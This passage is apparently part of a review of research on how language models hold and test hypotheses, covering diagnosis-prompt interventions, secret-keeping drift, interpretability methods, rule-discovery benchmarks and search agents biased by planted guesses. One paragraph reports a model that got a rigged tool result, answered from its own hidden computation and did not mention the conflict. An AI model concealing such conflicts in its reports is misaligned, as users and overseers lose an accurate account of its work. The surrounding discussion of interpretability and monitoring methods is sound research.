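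According to the graph, features for the patient's pregnancy, symptoms and test results activated features for preeclampsia. Pregnancy contributed most, followed by blood pressure, and the rest contributed weakly. The model also activated features for a rival explanation, disorders of the gallbladder and bile ducts. The preeclampsia features then activated features for other signs of the disease, including vision problems and protein in the urine, and these features led to the model's two most likely answers.

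The researchers next suppressed the preeclampsia features in the real model without changing the prompt. The features for the associated symptoms switched off, and the most likely answer became decreased appetite, a common symptom of gallbladder and bile duct disorders.

This intervention provides evidence that the graph alone could not. If the symptoms had produced the guess and the question separately, suppressing the guess would have left the question unchanged. Interfering with a model can make it produce almost anything, but here the model switched to a symptom of the rival diagnosis, as expected if the leading diagnosis determines the question.

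Suppressing the preeclampsia features might only have made words about vision less likely, leaving "decreased appetite" as the next candidate for reasons unrelated to the gallbladder. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) distinguishes edits that change a value the model goes on to use from edits that only push it towards a particular output. The researchers trained models to track the state of a system with known rules, then altered the internal representation of one state without changing the visible text. The models applied the next operation to the altered state, so that edit did change what they were computing with, but other edits may not. Replacing preeclampsia with a third diagnosis would be a stronger test. The team that suppressed the preeclampsia features made a similar replacement when they swapped Texas for California, but they don't report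 one for this prompt.

### Whether the model compared the diagnoses

The question about vision is a positive test of preeclampsia. It also helps distinguish the two diagnoses, because gallbladder disease doesn't normally affect sight, so the model's hypothesis led it to a good question. But the graph shows a chain from the favoured diagnosis to its typical symptoms, with no sign that the model compared the two diagnoses. That chain could equally have led to a symptom that both diseases cause.

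Lindsey and colleagues traced three similar prompts, though they report no interventions for them.

| Patient | Symptom the model chose | Candidate diagnoses in the graph |
|---|---|---|
| Woman of 35 with a severe headache that began at the gym | Neck stiffness | Bleeding around the brain; meningitis |
| Woman of 24 with headache, confusion, fever and a stiff neck | Rash | Meningitis |
| Man of 45 with fatigue, breathlessness and swollen ankles | Chest pain | Heart failure; acute coronary syndrome (a sudden loss of blood flow to the heart) |

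A stiff neck can occur with both of the first patient's possible diagnoses, so asking about it would do little to separate them, although it could help distinguish either from an ordinary headache. For the second patient, the model wrote that a rash would help distinguish meningitis from other causes. In their account of the graph, the researchers mention only meningitis features making "rash" more likely. The model's explanation may therefore give a good reason for asking about a rash without describing how the model arrived at the question.

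Asking the third patient about chest pain is an excellent choice, since acute coronary syndrome is more likely than heart failure to cause sudden, severe pain. But features for both diagnoses made the model more likely to ask about it, which would also happen if the model were simply looking for a symptom associated with either. The researchers couldn't tell from the graph whether the model had considered how likely the pain was under each diagnosis, or whether it was influenced by the immediate threat to life from acute coronary syndrome.

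### How far the case can be generalized

The preeclampsia result comes from one prompt with textbook symptoms, selected from the successes of a method that worked on only about a quarter of prompts. The model completed a sentence without receiving a reply or choosing a second question, so the case can't show how new evidence changes a hypothesis or when a model stops asking questions. Current models are also far more capable than Claude 3.5 Haiku. Lindsey and colleagues add that the model seems to use many rules of thumb in parallel, some less clinically sound than others.

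Queloz and Beckmann (2026) discuss those parallel mechanisms in a philosophical paper, *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*. They compare a language model to a jury that works in relays. A new panel arrives each morning, reads some of the notes that earlier panels left on a table, and adds its own, some perceptive and some mistaken. The jury eventually delivers a single verdict, which hides how many voices contributed. If a person explains a disease well, we can usually infer that they can also diagnose it. Queloz and Beckmann argue that this inference is risky with a language model, because a different combination of mechanisms may produce the next answer.

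They think the preeclampsia case justifies only local trust. They say a model understands something when sound mechanisms control its output and the model reliably uses them where they apply. The intervention suggests that a sound mechanism controlled this answer, but one prompt can't show that the model would use it for another patient.

Their account also affects how to interpret failed interventions. If several combinations of mechanisms can do the same job, suppressing a hypothesis may not change the question the model asks, because another mechanism takes over. A successful intervention is therefore stronger evidence that a hypothesis influences the question than a failed one is that it doesn't.

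### Whether a hidden hypothesis lasts between turns

In a longer interview, the model might carry its hypothesis from one question to the next or form it again each time. In a standard chat, the model has only the visible conversation to work from. *LLMs Can't Play Hangman* (Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues, 2026) reports that some models write private reasoning before each reply, but standard interfaces discard it between turns.

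A language model whose only memory is the conversation provably can't keep an arbitrary secret reliably. Suppose the model is hosting a game of Hangman, two words still fit the visible pattern, and the player guesses a letter that only one of them contains. The right reply depends on which word the model chose at the start. But the conversation is the same either way, so the choice doesn't affect how likely the model is to give each reply. The model can reliably answer according to its chosen word only if the conversation reveals that word.

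Baldelli and colleagues tested four open models on a secret-word game by copying the conversation after four turns. In one copy they asked the model for its secret word, and in the others they asked about five words that still fitted, including the one revealed. The models confirmed the revealed word and no other in 2% to 12% of games. That rose to 82% to 98% when the models could keep all their private reasoning. In a second task, the models played patients with a hidden disease, and keeping the reasoning raised consistency from 2–26% to 16–82%.

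In *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) tracked a model's secret choice from turn to turn. The model chose one of ten numbers, or one of ten entities such as animals, and a second model tried to identify it with yes-or-no questions. After every turn, the researchers asked the first model which item it had chosen, in a copy of the conversation so that the question couldn't affect the game. The table shows the drift rate, which is the number of times the model's reported choice changed as a percentage of the number of turns.

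| Model | Numbers | Entities |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 43% | 23% |
| Seed-1.6 | 17% | 11% |
| Seed-1.6 with reasoning | 29% | 11% |
| DeepSeek-v3.1 | 38% | 38% |
| DeepSeek-v3.1 with reasoning | 54% | 27% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 100% | 12% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning | 71% | 33% |

The answer changed at least once in almost every game. The researchers also trained another model, Qwen-2.5-14B, to keep its answers close to its first one. The training reduced its drift rate with numbers from 37% to 14%, but its answer still changed at least once in 95% of games.

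Luo and colleagues describe this as drift in the model's internal belief, but they measured that belief by asking the model to name its target, so their figures describe only stated targets. A model that had never chosen a target could produce the same results by naming a suitable item whenever it was asked, which would be a simple explanation for Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 100%.

A guess the model holds as the questioner also differs from a secret it holds as the answerer, because the guess rests on evidence that remains in the conversation, while the secret is arbitrary. If the model rereads the pregnant patient's details five turns later, it can reach preeclampsia again by the same path. Its earlier questions about vision and swelling might also lead it back to that diagnosis. A guess should change when the evidence does, so drift isn't necessarily a fault in a questioner. At most, the secret-keeping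 experiments suggest that a questioner's guess with little support could change between turns without any visible sign.

A model can also reuse a guess it made earlier in the text by drawing on its activations from that point. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which Claude Opus 4.6 had to use a software tool to solve an arithmetic problem. The right answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict. An attribution graph indicated that the model had computed an answer ending in 91 while reading the problem, and later gave that more weight than the tool's result.

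The model therefore kept an unwritten answer throughout its inquiry, and that answer outweighed the evidence the inquiry produced. The early answer was correct here, but the same mechanism could preserve a wrong diagnosis. This result is compatible with Baldelli and colleagues' proof because the written problem determined the answer, whereas nothing in the text determines a secret word.

### Reading hypotheses while a model works

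Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found the early answer with a natural language autoencoder, a method that describes a model's activity in plain English. It consists of two language models. One turns an activation into a short description, and the other tries to reconstruct the activation from the description alone. Training rewards accurate reconstruction, so the description has to preserve information about the activation. Researchers don't need to decide in advance which hypotheses to look for.

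The researchers used it to investigate why early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In five conversations, the descriptions repeatedly mentioned the language of the eventual reply long before the model used it, and rarely mentioned other foreign languages. The model had apparently guessed the user's native language from faint and misleading cues. The researchers traced this behavior to faulty training examples in which the prompt had been translated into English but the reply had not. This is good evidence that a hidden guess can persist through a conversation, although the guess affected how the model replied, not what it asked.

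The descriptions also contain many false details. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues put more trust in general themes than in specific claims, especially themes that recur from one token to the next. They also tested whether a description was related to the model's behaviour. For the rhyming couplet about the rabbit, they changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description, converted the difference into an activation and added it to the model. This changed the rhyme about half the time.

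Other methods could follow a diagnosis through an interview more directly. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes activation oracles, which are models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. A researcher could ask one which disease the other model currently favours. The Jacobian lens lists words that a model's activity makes it more likely to output, now or later. Anthropic's *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026) reports that the lens showed Claude Sonnet 4.5 had detected a bug in code it was reading. In its basic form, however, the lens identifies only concepts that fit in a single token, and many disease names are longer than that.

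Reading a hypothesis is easier than showing that it guides an action. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied an open model, gpt-oss-20b, as it moved through a small maze, collecting a key to open a door. They interrupted its reasoning at many points and made it choose a move immediately. Its preferred move typically became fixed about halfway through the reasoning. When the reasoning included an explicit statement of a move, the preference had usually settled hundreds of tokens earlier.

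But the model did not always act on the information inside it. In three failures the researchers examined, it correctly reported that a wall blocked its chosen direction and went that way anyway. When they inserted written reasoning from another decision, the model's choice followed that reasoning, but editing the model's activations had limited effect. *Interpretability without actionability* (2026) reports a similar gap in clinical triage (deciding how urgently patients need care), where methods that edit a model's internal activity could not correct errors even though its internal representations were nearly perfect.

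*Human Interventions as Labels* (2026) comes closest to testing question-asking itself. It examines agents that must either ask the user to clarify a request or act on it. Probes predicted the agents' choice almost perfectly. For Qwen models, however, a simple classifier that used only facts about the prompt did nearly as well, so the researchers put little weight on the probes and relied on causal tests, which concern whether the agent asks at all.

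No published study appears to have swapped a model's favoured diagnosis during a live interview to see whether its next question changed. The preeclampsia prompt is the most direct causal evidence so far that a hidden hypothesis can determine what a model asks.

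## Rule-discovery experiments

Rule-discovery games, unlike the preeclampsia prompt, can show how a hypothesis shapes a whole inquiry, because the player proposes many tests and writes down a guess alongside them. Researchers know the true rule, so they can tell when a guess is wrong and whether the next test could have exposed the mistake. But they must assume that the written guess is the player's working hypothesis.

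### Wason's students

In *On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task*, Wason (1960) gave the 2-4-6 puzzle to 29 psychology undergraduates. The students wrote a reason for each triple they proposed and announced a rule when they felt highly confident. If the rule was wrong, Wason told them so and they carried on, for up to 45 minutes.

Six students were right at their first announcement, 22 were wrong, and one never announced a rule. On average, the six had tried eight triples before announcing, and the 22 had tried fewer than four. Students tended to keep their early ideas. For 18 of the 22, the reason they gave for their first triple became at least part of the rule they announced. Even after Wason told students that a rule was wrong, their next triple still fitted it more than half the time. Three students announced the same rule again in different words, apparently believing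 they had changed it.

To measure how the students tested their ideas, Wason compared each written reason with its own triple and with every later one. He then divided the number of triples that conflicted with the reasons by the number that fitted them. This ratio averaged 1.79 for the six students whose first announced rule was correct and 0.24 for the 22 whose first rule was wrong. Fifteen of the 22 proposed no conflicting triples before announcing that rule.

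A student can have a high ratio without trying to prove an idea wrong. One of the six proposed 8, 10, 12 as "even numbers increasing in two's", then 2, 6, 10 as "even numbers increasing in four's", and eventually reached "ascending numbers". All nine of her triples fitted the reasons she wrote beside them, so by her own account they were all positive tests. Her ratio was high because she kept changing her mind, and her later triples conflicted with her earlier reasons. Another of the six suspected that the highest number had to come last, and she proposed 10, 6, 4 to try to prove that idea wrong.

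### Language models in the number game

*WILT* (2024) had already turned the puzzle into a test for language models, and according to Jhaveri and colleagues, no model found more than 26% of its rules. Their own experiment is larger and also examines which triples the models choose. It uses 16 rules in four groups, and each starting triple fits all four rules in its group, so the model can't tell from the triple which rule is the right one. For example, 79, 43, 31 fits the rules "all prime", "all positive", "never increasing" and "at least one prime". Each group has five starting triples, and each triple is played once with each of the group's four rules, which makes 80 games.

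A game lasts 45 rounds, with one guess and one test in each, and the model gets no feedback on the guess. If $I_e$ and $C_e$ are the numbers of negative and positive tests in game $e$, up to the first correct guess, the measure of confirmation bias is

$$\text{I:C} = \frac{\sum_e I_e}{\sum_e C_e}$$

A ratio of 0.25 means one negative test for every four positive ones. The researchers modelled this ratio on Wason's, but they compared each triple only with the guess announced just before it, and they pooled the tests from all games instead of averaging over players. The models' figures are therefore not directly comparable with his 1.79 and 0.24.

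The paper counts eleven models, but three of them are Qwen3 models that were tested twice, once without thinking mode and once with it. In thinking mode, a model writes out its reasoning before it replies.

| Model | Thinking | Games solved, of 80 | Solved at the first guess | Ratio of negative to positive tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Off | 5 | 1 | 0.35 |
| Qwen3-8B | On | 17 | 7 | 0.15 |
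| Qwen3-14B | Off | 18 | 14 | 0.72 |
| Qwen3-14B | On | 27 | 10 | 0.19 |
| Qwen3-32B | Off | 26 | 18 | 0.50 |
| Qwen3-32B | On | 33 | 12 | 0.14 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Off | 17 | 4 | 0.37 |
| GPT-4o | Off | 9 | 9 | 0.25 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | On | 28 | 6 | 0.32 |
| QwQ-32B | On | 40 | 9 | 0.36 |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | On | 58 | 7 | 0.66 |

Every model proposed more positive tests than negative ones. GPT-4o solved nine games with its first guess, before testing anything. In the other 71 games, it ran more than 3,000 tests and never found the rule. Across models and prompts, a higher ratio of negative to positive tests was associated with more solved games, with or without thinking. The researchers conclude that confirmation bias makes discovery slower and less frequent.

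Some of this correlation may exist because failing to solve a game lowers the ratio. A solved game contributes only the tests up to its first correct guess, while an unsolved one contributes all 45. For Qwen3-32B in thinking mode, unsolved games supplied more than four-fifths of the tests. A model that can't generate a new hypothesis may fill the remaining rounds with triples that fit its last guess, which would lower the ratio.

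Jhaveri and colleagues checked whether successful models simply start with better guesses. They gave three Qwen3 models a list of candidate rules, said all were equally likely, and allowed only four tests. A higher ratio was still associated with more success, but the correlation was modest (0.34).

### Thinking mode raised success with fewer negative tests

The Qwen3 results don't fit well with the idea that models fail because they seek confirmation. Turning on thinking mode raised the 32B model's success rate from 33% to 41% but lowered its ratio from 0.50 to 0.14. The two smaller models also solved more games and had lower ratios with thinking mode on.

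The improvement is larger without the games solved at the first guess. With thinking, the number of rules the 32B model found by testing rose from eight to 21, and the 14B model's number rose from four to 17. The 32B model's ratio also fell in solved games alone, from 0.54 to 0.24, so how the games are counted doesn't fully explain the lower ratio. Jhaveri and colleagues accept that the gains from thinking did not come from reduced confirmation bias.

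One possible reason is that some of the negative tests with thinking turned off were accidents. In that mode the Qwen3 models wrote about seven or eight tokens per turn, enough to propose a triple but not to check whether it fitted their own guess. In one published example, a model said that all the numbers were prime and then proposed 2, 4, 35. It may have been trying to disprove its rule or may have made a mistake, but the triple counts as a negative test in the ratio either way.

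Positive tests can also be informative in this game. If a model sees 97, 67, 37 and guesses "decreasing numbers" when the rule is "all prime", the positive test 9, 6, 3 gets a "no" and refutes the guess. Some hidden rules are very narrow. Only one triple in 1,000 from the range used has all three numbers ending in 1, whereas seven in eight contain at least one odd number. A reasoning model may choose better positive tests or learn more from the answers, but the ratio would not measure either of these differences.

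### Two remedies from psychology

Jhaveri and colleagues tried two methods that had helped people with the 2-4-6 puzzle. In Think-in-Opposites, the player's instructions are to pick one feature of the example, propose a triple that is opposite in that respect, and see whether it still fits the rule. In Dual-Goal, the player has to find two rules, one for triples called DAX and one for triples called MED. MED triples are those that don't fit the original rule. Having to find a rule for them gives the player a reason to learn about them, and the player hears "MED" instead of "no" after proposing one.

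In one example from the paper, the starting triple is 12, −36, −36 and the hidden rule is that all the numbers are even. With the ordinary prompt, the model guesses that the second and third numbers must be equal. It proposes 2, 4, 4 and then 4, 6, 6, gets "yes" both times, and keeps its guess. With Dual-Goal, it makes the same first guess but proposes 2, 4, 6. That triple is labeled DAX, meaning it fits the rule, so the second and third numbers don't have to be equal.

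| | Ordinary prompt | Think-in-Opposites | Dual-Goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average success with thinking | 42% | 55% | 57% |
| Average success without thinking | 19% | 25% | 13% |

The paper's headline result, a rise from 42% to 56%, averages the two remedies and applies only to models in thinking mode. Without thinking, models did worse with Dual-Goal, and neither remedy reliably changed the ratio. Even with thinking, the benefit could depend on the rule. Dual-Goal raised Gemini-2.5-Pro's success rate from 40% to 93% on rules about positive and negative numbers, but lowered it from 87% to 53% on rules about odd and even numbers. Each of these last four percentages comes from only 15 games.

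The remedies may also help in ways other than producing more negative tests. Think-in-Opposites raised QwQ-32B's success from 50% to 59%, while its ratio rose only from 0.36 to 0.37. In the games with a list of candidate rules, the same prompt raised the ratio of all three Qwen3 models by at least two-thirds, but only the smallest solved noticeably more games. The researchers suggest that those games were too easy for strategy to matter much.

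The Think-in-Opposites prompt also includes advice on interpreting the answer. If the opposite triple still fits the rule, the feature is probably irrelevant; if it doesn't fit, the feature may be crucial. The prompt could therefore help a model that asks reasonable questions but draws the wrong conclusions from the answers. Giving models only the advice about interpretation could separate its effect from that of the advice about choosing triples.

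### Training on the transcripts

The researchers also tried to make the habit permanent. A teacher model played 1,600 games with the Think-in-Opposites prompt, using different rules from those in the evaluation. A student model then learned to reproduce the teacher's reasoning and choice of triple at each test, but was given only the ordinary prompt. The training data included games the teacher lost.

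| Student | Teacher | Success | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | None | 21% | 0.15 |
| Qwen3-8B | Itself, with Think-in-Opposites | 35% | 0.31 |
| Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-32B, with the ordinary prompt | 44% | 0.22 |
| Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-32B, with Think-in-Opposites | 59% | 0.38 |
| Qwen3-32B | None | 41% | 0.14 |
| Qwen3-32B | Itself, with Think-in-Opposites | 64% | 0.33 |

Training clearly helped the 32B model, and the 8B model did best when it learned from the larger model's play with Think-in-Opposites. But the 8B model also doubled its success by copying the larger model's ordinary play, in which negative tests were rare. It must have learned something useful besides running negative tests, perhaps how to reason better about the answers.

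To see whether the training carried over to a different problem, Jhaveri and colleagues used the Blicket test, which developmental psychologists designed to study how children reason about causes. The player has a machine and several objects, some of which are "blickets" that can switch the machine on. The player places objects on the machine to find out which ones are blickets and what rule the machine follows. Any one blicket is enough under an OR rule, while an AND rule requires all of them together. The researchers added an XOR rule, which requires exactly one. Their 192 games had four or eight objects, of which two or three were blickets.

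*Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning* (2026) illustrates why the AND rule is tricky with an example in which two of five objects, A and B, are blickets. The agent tries A alone, and the machine stays off. An agent that assumes any blicket works alone will wrongly rule out A, and if it then tests the other objects one at a time, it will rule them all out too. It has to try combinations that would be pointless if its current hypothesis were true. In the paper's experiments, every agent solved every OR-rule game.

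After training on its own number-game transcripts, Qwen3-32B solved 77% of the Blicket games, up from 57%. This is good evidence of transfer, although the untrained model did better (86%) when given a Think-in-Opposites prompt written for the Blicket test. The 8B model improved from 32% to only 34%, or to 38% when it had learned from the larger model. These smaller gains could easily be due to chance, so transfer is well supported only for the 32B model.

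The last test used difficult mathematics problems. Whenever a model gave a wrong answer, the researchers told it so and let it try again, up to five times. On the AIME 2025 competition problems, the trained 8B model eventually solved 60%, compared with 33% for the untrained one. On a second set, it solved 40%, compared with 30%. The 32B model's gains were small enough to be due to chance.

The researchers see the mathematics result as a reduction in something like confirmation bias. But the model doesn't choose any evidence in this task. Whatever it does, it finds out when its answer is wrong. The result suggests that the smaller model became more willing to abandon a failed approach. The researchers didn't report results for a model trained on ordinary game transcripts, so the improvement might also come from practice at long, multi-turn problems.

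### Word categories instead of numbers

Bertolazzi and colleagues designed FalsifyBench, a word-category benchmark, so that the player's first guess would be too narrow. The answer in each of its 100 games is animal, artifact, body part, food or plant. The player has 20 turns, and on each it either proposes three more words or makes a formal guess. Unlike in the number game, the player learns whether its guess is right.

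The researchers tested 12 models, and GPT-5.2-Chat did best, solving 75% of the games. GPT-OSS-120B solved 68% and GLM-5 solved 58%. Of the models that don't reason before replying, DeepSeek-V3.1 did best at 41%, and the others solved 33% to 35%. Some small reasoning models did worse than all of these, with Qwen3.5-9B solving 21% and GPT-5-Nano 12%.

Models that relied more on positive tests generally solved fewer games (a correlation of −0.78). Positive tests made up 27% of GPT-5.2-Chat's tests but 82% of those by Llama-4-Maverick, which doesn't reason first. The pattern also appeared within individual models. For example, 20% of GPT-5.2-Chat's tests were positive in the games it won, compared with 50% in the games it lost. The correlation is therefore less likely to merely reflect stronger models being better at everything, although harder games could still cause both more positive tests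 and more failures.

Each model also played the oracle in its own games, deciding whether the proposed words fitted the rule. A human annotator checked a sample of these decisions and found most models were right about 85% to 95% of the time. In a statistical model of all 1,200 games, the share of positive tests had a large effect on success, but the oracle's mistakes had no clear effect.

GPT-5-Mini compared the playing model's hypothesis with the true rule at every test. For almost all the models, it judged the hypothesis too narrow in more than half of the tests, as intended. GPT-OSS-20B refuted its own hypothesis with 59% of its tests, and Llama-4-Maverick with 18%.

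Choosing better tests would not have prevented every failure. In lost games, a larger share of hypotheses overlapped with the true rule only partly, instead of moving up from a narrow category to a broader one, than in won games (27 percentage points larger for GPT-5.2-Chat). In one game that GPT-5.2-Chat lost, the opening words were "relay", "primary coil" and "solenoid", and the answer was "artifact". The model soon found that neither coils nor electricity mattered. By turn 11 it had learned that rocks, trees and rivers don't fit, and it guessed "man-made components of engineered systems", which would have been right without the words after "man-made".

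Instead, the model began to look for patterns in spelling. It proposed "chair", "car" and "computer" to test whether the words had to contain the letter "o". When it learned that all three fitted the rule, it guessed that this was the answer because it thought they all contained an "o", but only "computer" does. The model had gathered enough evidence, but it misread the words and failed to think of the right hypothesis.

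GPT-5.2-Chat proposed at least one hypothesis about the form of the words in 92% of the games it lost. These hypotheses may be as much a result of being stuck as a cause of losing. The model won in fewer than six turns on average, while lost games lasted all 20, so it had far more turns in which to try strange ideas.

### Does reasoning make models test differently?

In FalsifyBench, the stronger reasoning models made far fewer positive tests than models that reply directly, whose tests were 66% to 82% positive. In the number game, reasoning made Qwen3 models propose more positive tests. Both studies found that reasoning is usually associated with success, but their results differ on whether it is also associated with negative testing.

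The Qwen3 comparison is better evidence about the effect of reasoning, because it tests the same model with reasoning on and off. FalsifyBench compares models that also differ in size, age and training. GPT-5.2-Chat may make more negative tests because of how OpenAI trained it, and a Qwen3 model may not have learned to do so.

FalsifyBench's reply format may also exaggerate the difference. It puts the three words before the hypothesis, so a model that doesn't reason beforehand chooses its test before writing its guess, and the guess may just describe the words. If it does, the test will look positive whatever led the model to choose it. This can't happen in the number game, where the guess comes before the test.

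The two studies also classify tests differently. Jhaveri and colleagues run each triple through a program that represents the guess. In FalsifyBench, the same model that plays the game later judges whether the player meant to confirm or challenge its hypothesis. The judge labelled the test with "chair", "car" and "computer" as negative, presumably because two of the words have no "o". But the player's stated aim was to check a pattern it had noticed, and it afterwards treated all three words as fitting. A mistake can therefore be counted as an attempt at falsification, as in the number game.

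### A card game that separates testing from stopping

Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, built a third benchmark from the card game Eleusis. The model must discover a rule about which cards it may play, such as "only red cards" or "alternate between odd and even ranks". Each turn, it plays one of 12 cards in its hand, learns whether the rule allows that card, and writes down a tentative rule with a confidence out of ten. It can also make a formal guess. It loses two points for a wrong guess and one point for each turn of delay, so it should guess once it is at least 67% likely to be right.

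All the models were overconfident. When they reported 80% confidence, their accuracy was often closer to 20%. Most made too many wrong guesses, but GPT 5.2 Pro guessed too late. It solved 97% of the games, the most of any model, but after writing down the right rule it waited an average of 4.6 turns to guess it, a delay that a count of solved games wouldn't show. Hugging Face didn't analyse whether models preferred cards that fitted their tentative rules, so the benchmark shows how models decide when to stop testing but not whether their tests were biased.

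### Does the written guess guide the test?

All three games require the model to write down a hypothesis. To test whether these announcements were reliable, Jhaveri and colleagues took 100 of them from Qwen3-8B and had the model announce its guess ten more times from the same point in the game. On average, 82% of the new guesses matched the original, and in 88 of the 100 cases most of the ten matched. The announcements are therefore fairly stable, at least for this small model. But a model could announce the same rule every time and still choose its triples for some other reason, and the researchers didn't replace the announced rule with a different one to see whether the next triple changed.

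Models that reason may have several working hypotheses rather than one. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) examined the reasoning that models wrote while choosing batches of experiments, and found about seven hypotheses in each piece. Of nearly 27,000 hypotheses that argued for exploring something new, 94% mentioned at least one value that the model then included in its batch. The models' written ideas and their choices were clearly related, though some of these matches would have happened by chance because a batch contains several values.

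The number game may also make a model more likely to stick with its written guess, because the researchers deleted the model's reasoning after each turn. When the model chose a triple, its input included the one-line rule it had just announced, but not any alternatives from the deleted reasoning.

No one has measured this effect by playing the same game with and without the announcements. *Evaluating Inquiry Learning in LLM-Based Agents* (Knežević, Neshaei and colleagues, 2026) comes fairly close. Its agents had to discover an equation by changing the variables and observing the result. In one version, the agents chose when to write a hypothesis, and in the other they had to write one at set points. They found more equations in the second version, but that version also included an instruction to change one variable at a time and a check of each hypothesis against the true equation, either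 of which could explain the improvement.

The form of the written hypothesis might matter too. *Schema* (2026) describes an agent that writes its hypotheses as programs, so it can run them to make predictions and revise them when the predictions fail. The agent solved all 21 public games in DiG-bench, another set of hidden-rule problems. The low scores in the number game come from older models and are a poor guide to what current agents can do.

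### Games that reward negative tests

Both benchmarks favour negative tests, FalsifyBench by design and the number game because, as Jhaveri and colleagues say, its hidden rules are generally broad. Klayman and Ha's analysis therefore predicts that players who make more negative tests will do better. The correlations with success confirm that many models don't adapt to this kind of problem, but they don't show that the same models would ask poor questions when their first guess is too broad. A model that made only negative tests would look unbiased on both benchmarks, but if it guessed "animal" when the rule was "mammal", it would never discover its mistake.

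Games in which guesses are sometimes too narrow and sometimes too broad would be fairer, especially if researchers scored how well each test separated the remaining possibilities. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) comes closer to this with a task in which agents plan experiments to work out the mechanism of a chemical reaction. It separately scores how well an agent updates its beliefs, tells hypotheses apart, designs discriminating tests and predicts their results. Of the ten agents tested, the stronger ones did well at all four. The weaker ones often updated their beliefs and told hypotheses apart well, but were less reliable at designing an experiment to decide between them. Expert ratings gave some support to the experiment-design scores, but supported the prediction scores more consistently.

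## Search experiments with planted hypotheses

Researchers can test whether a guess changes an inquiry by changing the guess. The studies of number and word games didn't do this, but Xiao and Yu did, using agents that search for documents. They planted right and wrong guesses in the prompt. They knew which documents contradicted each guess, so they could also trace how far that evidence got in the agents' process.

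### One question, four openings

The experiments use 1,000 fictional worlds, each with a question and 19 to 29 documents, typically 17 or 18 words long. A program made up the names, dates and relationships so that models couldn't answer from memory. Only 200 of the worlds test planted guesses. The other 800 test the effects of search result order and of having already worked on a dead end.

In the world of the Tannerholt Meridian Tables, three first-hand records from the period name the true author, Dagny Vantiel. Three later records credit Maren Corvane, and the remaining documents are irrelevant. The agent gets one of four prompts: the question alone, the question with a user's tentative guess of Corvane, the same with Vantiel, or the question with an instruction to state its own hypothesis before searching. Everything else stays the same, including the limit of eight searches and document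 openings. Each search result shows only a title and a nine-word snippet. Counter-evidence means any document that supports Vantiel, whether or not the prompt contains a guess.

Xiao and Yu tested ten models but excluded one, Anthropic's Fable 5, from the results on guesses. It returned no usable answer in 63 of 200 trials without a guess and in 31 with a wrong guess, so a comparison between the two conditions would be unreliable.

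### Where the accuracy was lost

The table compares trials with no guess and trials with the user's wrong guess. The last column covers only trials in which the agent opened counter-evidence, and gives the share that ended with the wrong candidate anyway.

| Model | Accuracy lost (points) | Counter-evidence in the results | Counter-evidence opened | Wrong candidate despite opening it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
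| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.5 | 76% → 21% | 76% → 21% | 19% → 12% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 42.0 | 76% → 35% | 76% → 33% | 1% → 0% |
| Qwen3-Next | 34.0 | 76% → 66% | 58% → 26% | 2% → 6% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 21.5 | 76% → 75% | 75% → 68% | 23% → 45% |
| GLM-5 | 21.2 | 76% → 75% | 76% → 74% | 1% → 25% |
| Haiku 4.5 | 15.2 | 75% → 75% | 75% → 74% | 5% → 18% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | No clear loss | 76% → 76% | 74% → 75% | 0% → 0% |
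| Sonnet 5 | No clear loss | 80% → 81% | 77% → 78% | 1% → 1% |
| Opus 5 | No clear loss | 77% → 79% | 77% → 77% | 0% → 0% |

The two GPT-5.6 models lost accuracy at the first stage, because of what they searched for rather than how they read the results. When the prompt contained a wrong guess, their searches seldom brought up a document that contradicted it. When one did appear, they nearly always opened it, and they were no more likely than before to stick with the wrong name.

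Counter-evidence usually appeared in Qwen3-Next's search results, but when it did, the model opened it in only 39% of trials with a wrong guess, compared with 77% without a guess. MiniMax M2.5, GLM-5 and Haiku 4.5 found and opened counter-evidence almost as often with a wrong guess as without one, but then named the wrong author more often. Based on the published rates, trials in which they opened counter-evidence and still named the wrong author account for more than half of the accuracy each of the three lost.

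That last failure is not always a misreading. Each author has three documents, so the agent has to decide that first-hand records outweigh later ones. An agent that thought the two sides were evenly matched might reasonably let the user's opinion settle the question. The conditional figures also compare different sets of trials, since Luna opened counter-evidence in 151 trials without a guess and 41 with a wrong guess.

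Three of Anthropic's models showed no measurable loss. For Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 5, the results are precise enough to rule out an average effect of more than five points in either direction. So a user's wrong guess doesn't always harm a search, at least when the documents are short and the agent has more calls than it needs.

### Telling the agent to look for contrary evidence

If the stages differ between models, different remedies should suit different models. Xiao and Yu added one of two instructions to the prompts that contained a wrong guess. One was to search for evidence against the agent's leading hypothesis before answering. The other was to open at least one source supporting each candidate the agent had seen. The table gives the changes in percentage points.

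| Model | Contrary evidence: accuracy | Contrary evidence: opened | Both sides: accuracy | Both sides: opened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | +30.0 | +34.0 | +16.5 | +20.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | +40.0 | +39.5 | +21.0 | +21.0 |
| Qwen3-Next | +23.0 | +22.5 | +1.5 | +4.0 |
| GLM-5 | +30.1 | +1.5 | +11.2 | +0.5 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | −10.5 | +7.0 | −12.5 | +4.0 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | −1.0 | +0.5 | −2.0 | −1.0 |

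The results for the GPT-5.6 models are what the stage analysis would predict. Looking for contrary evidence recovered most of the missing documents and most of the lost accuracy. Reading both sides helped about half as much, perhaps because an agent that has seen only Corvane's name doesn't know what the other side is.

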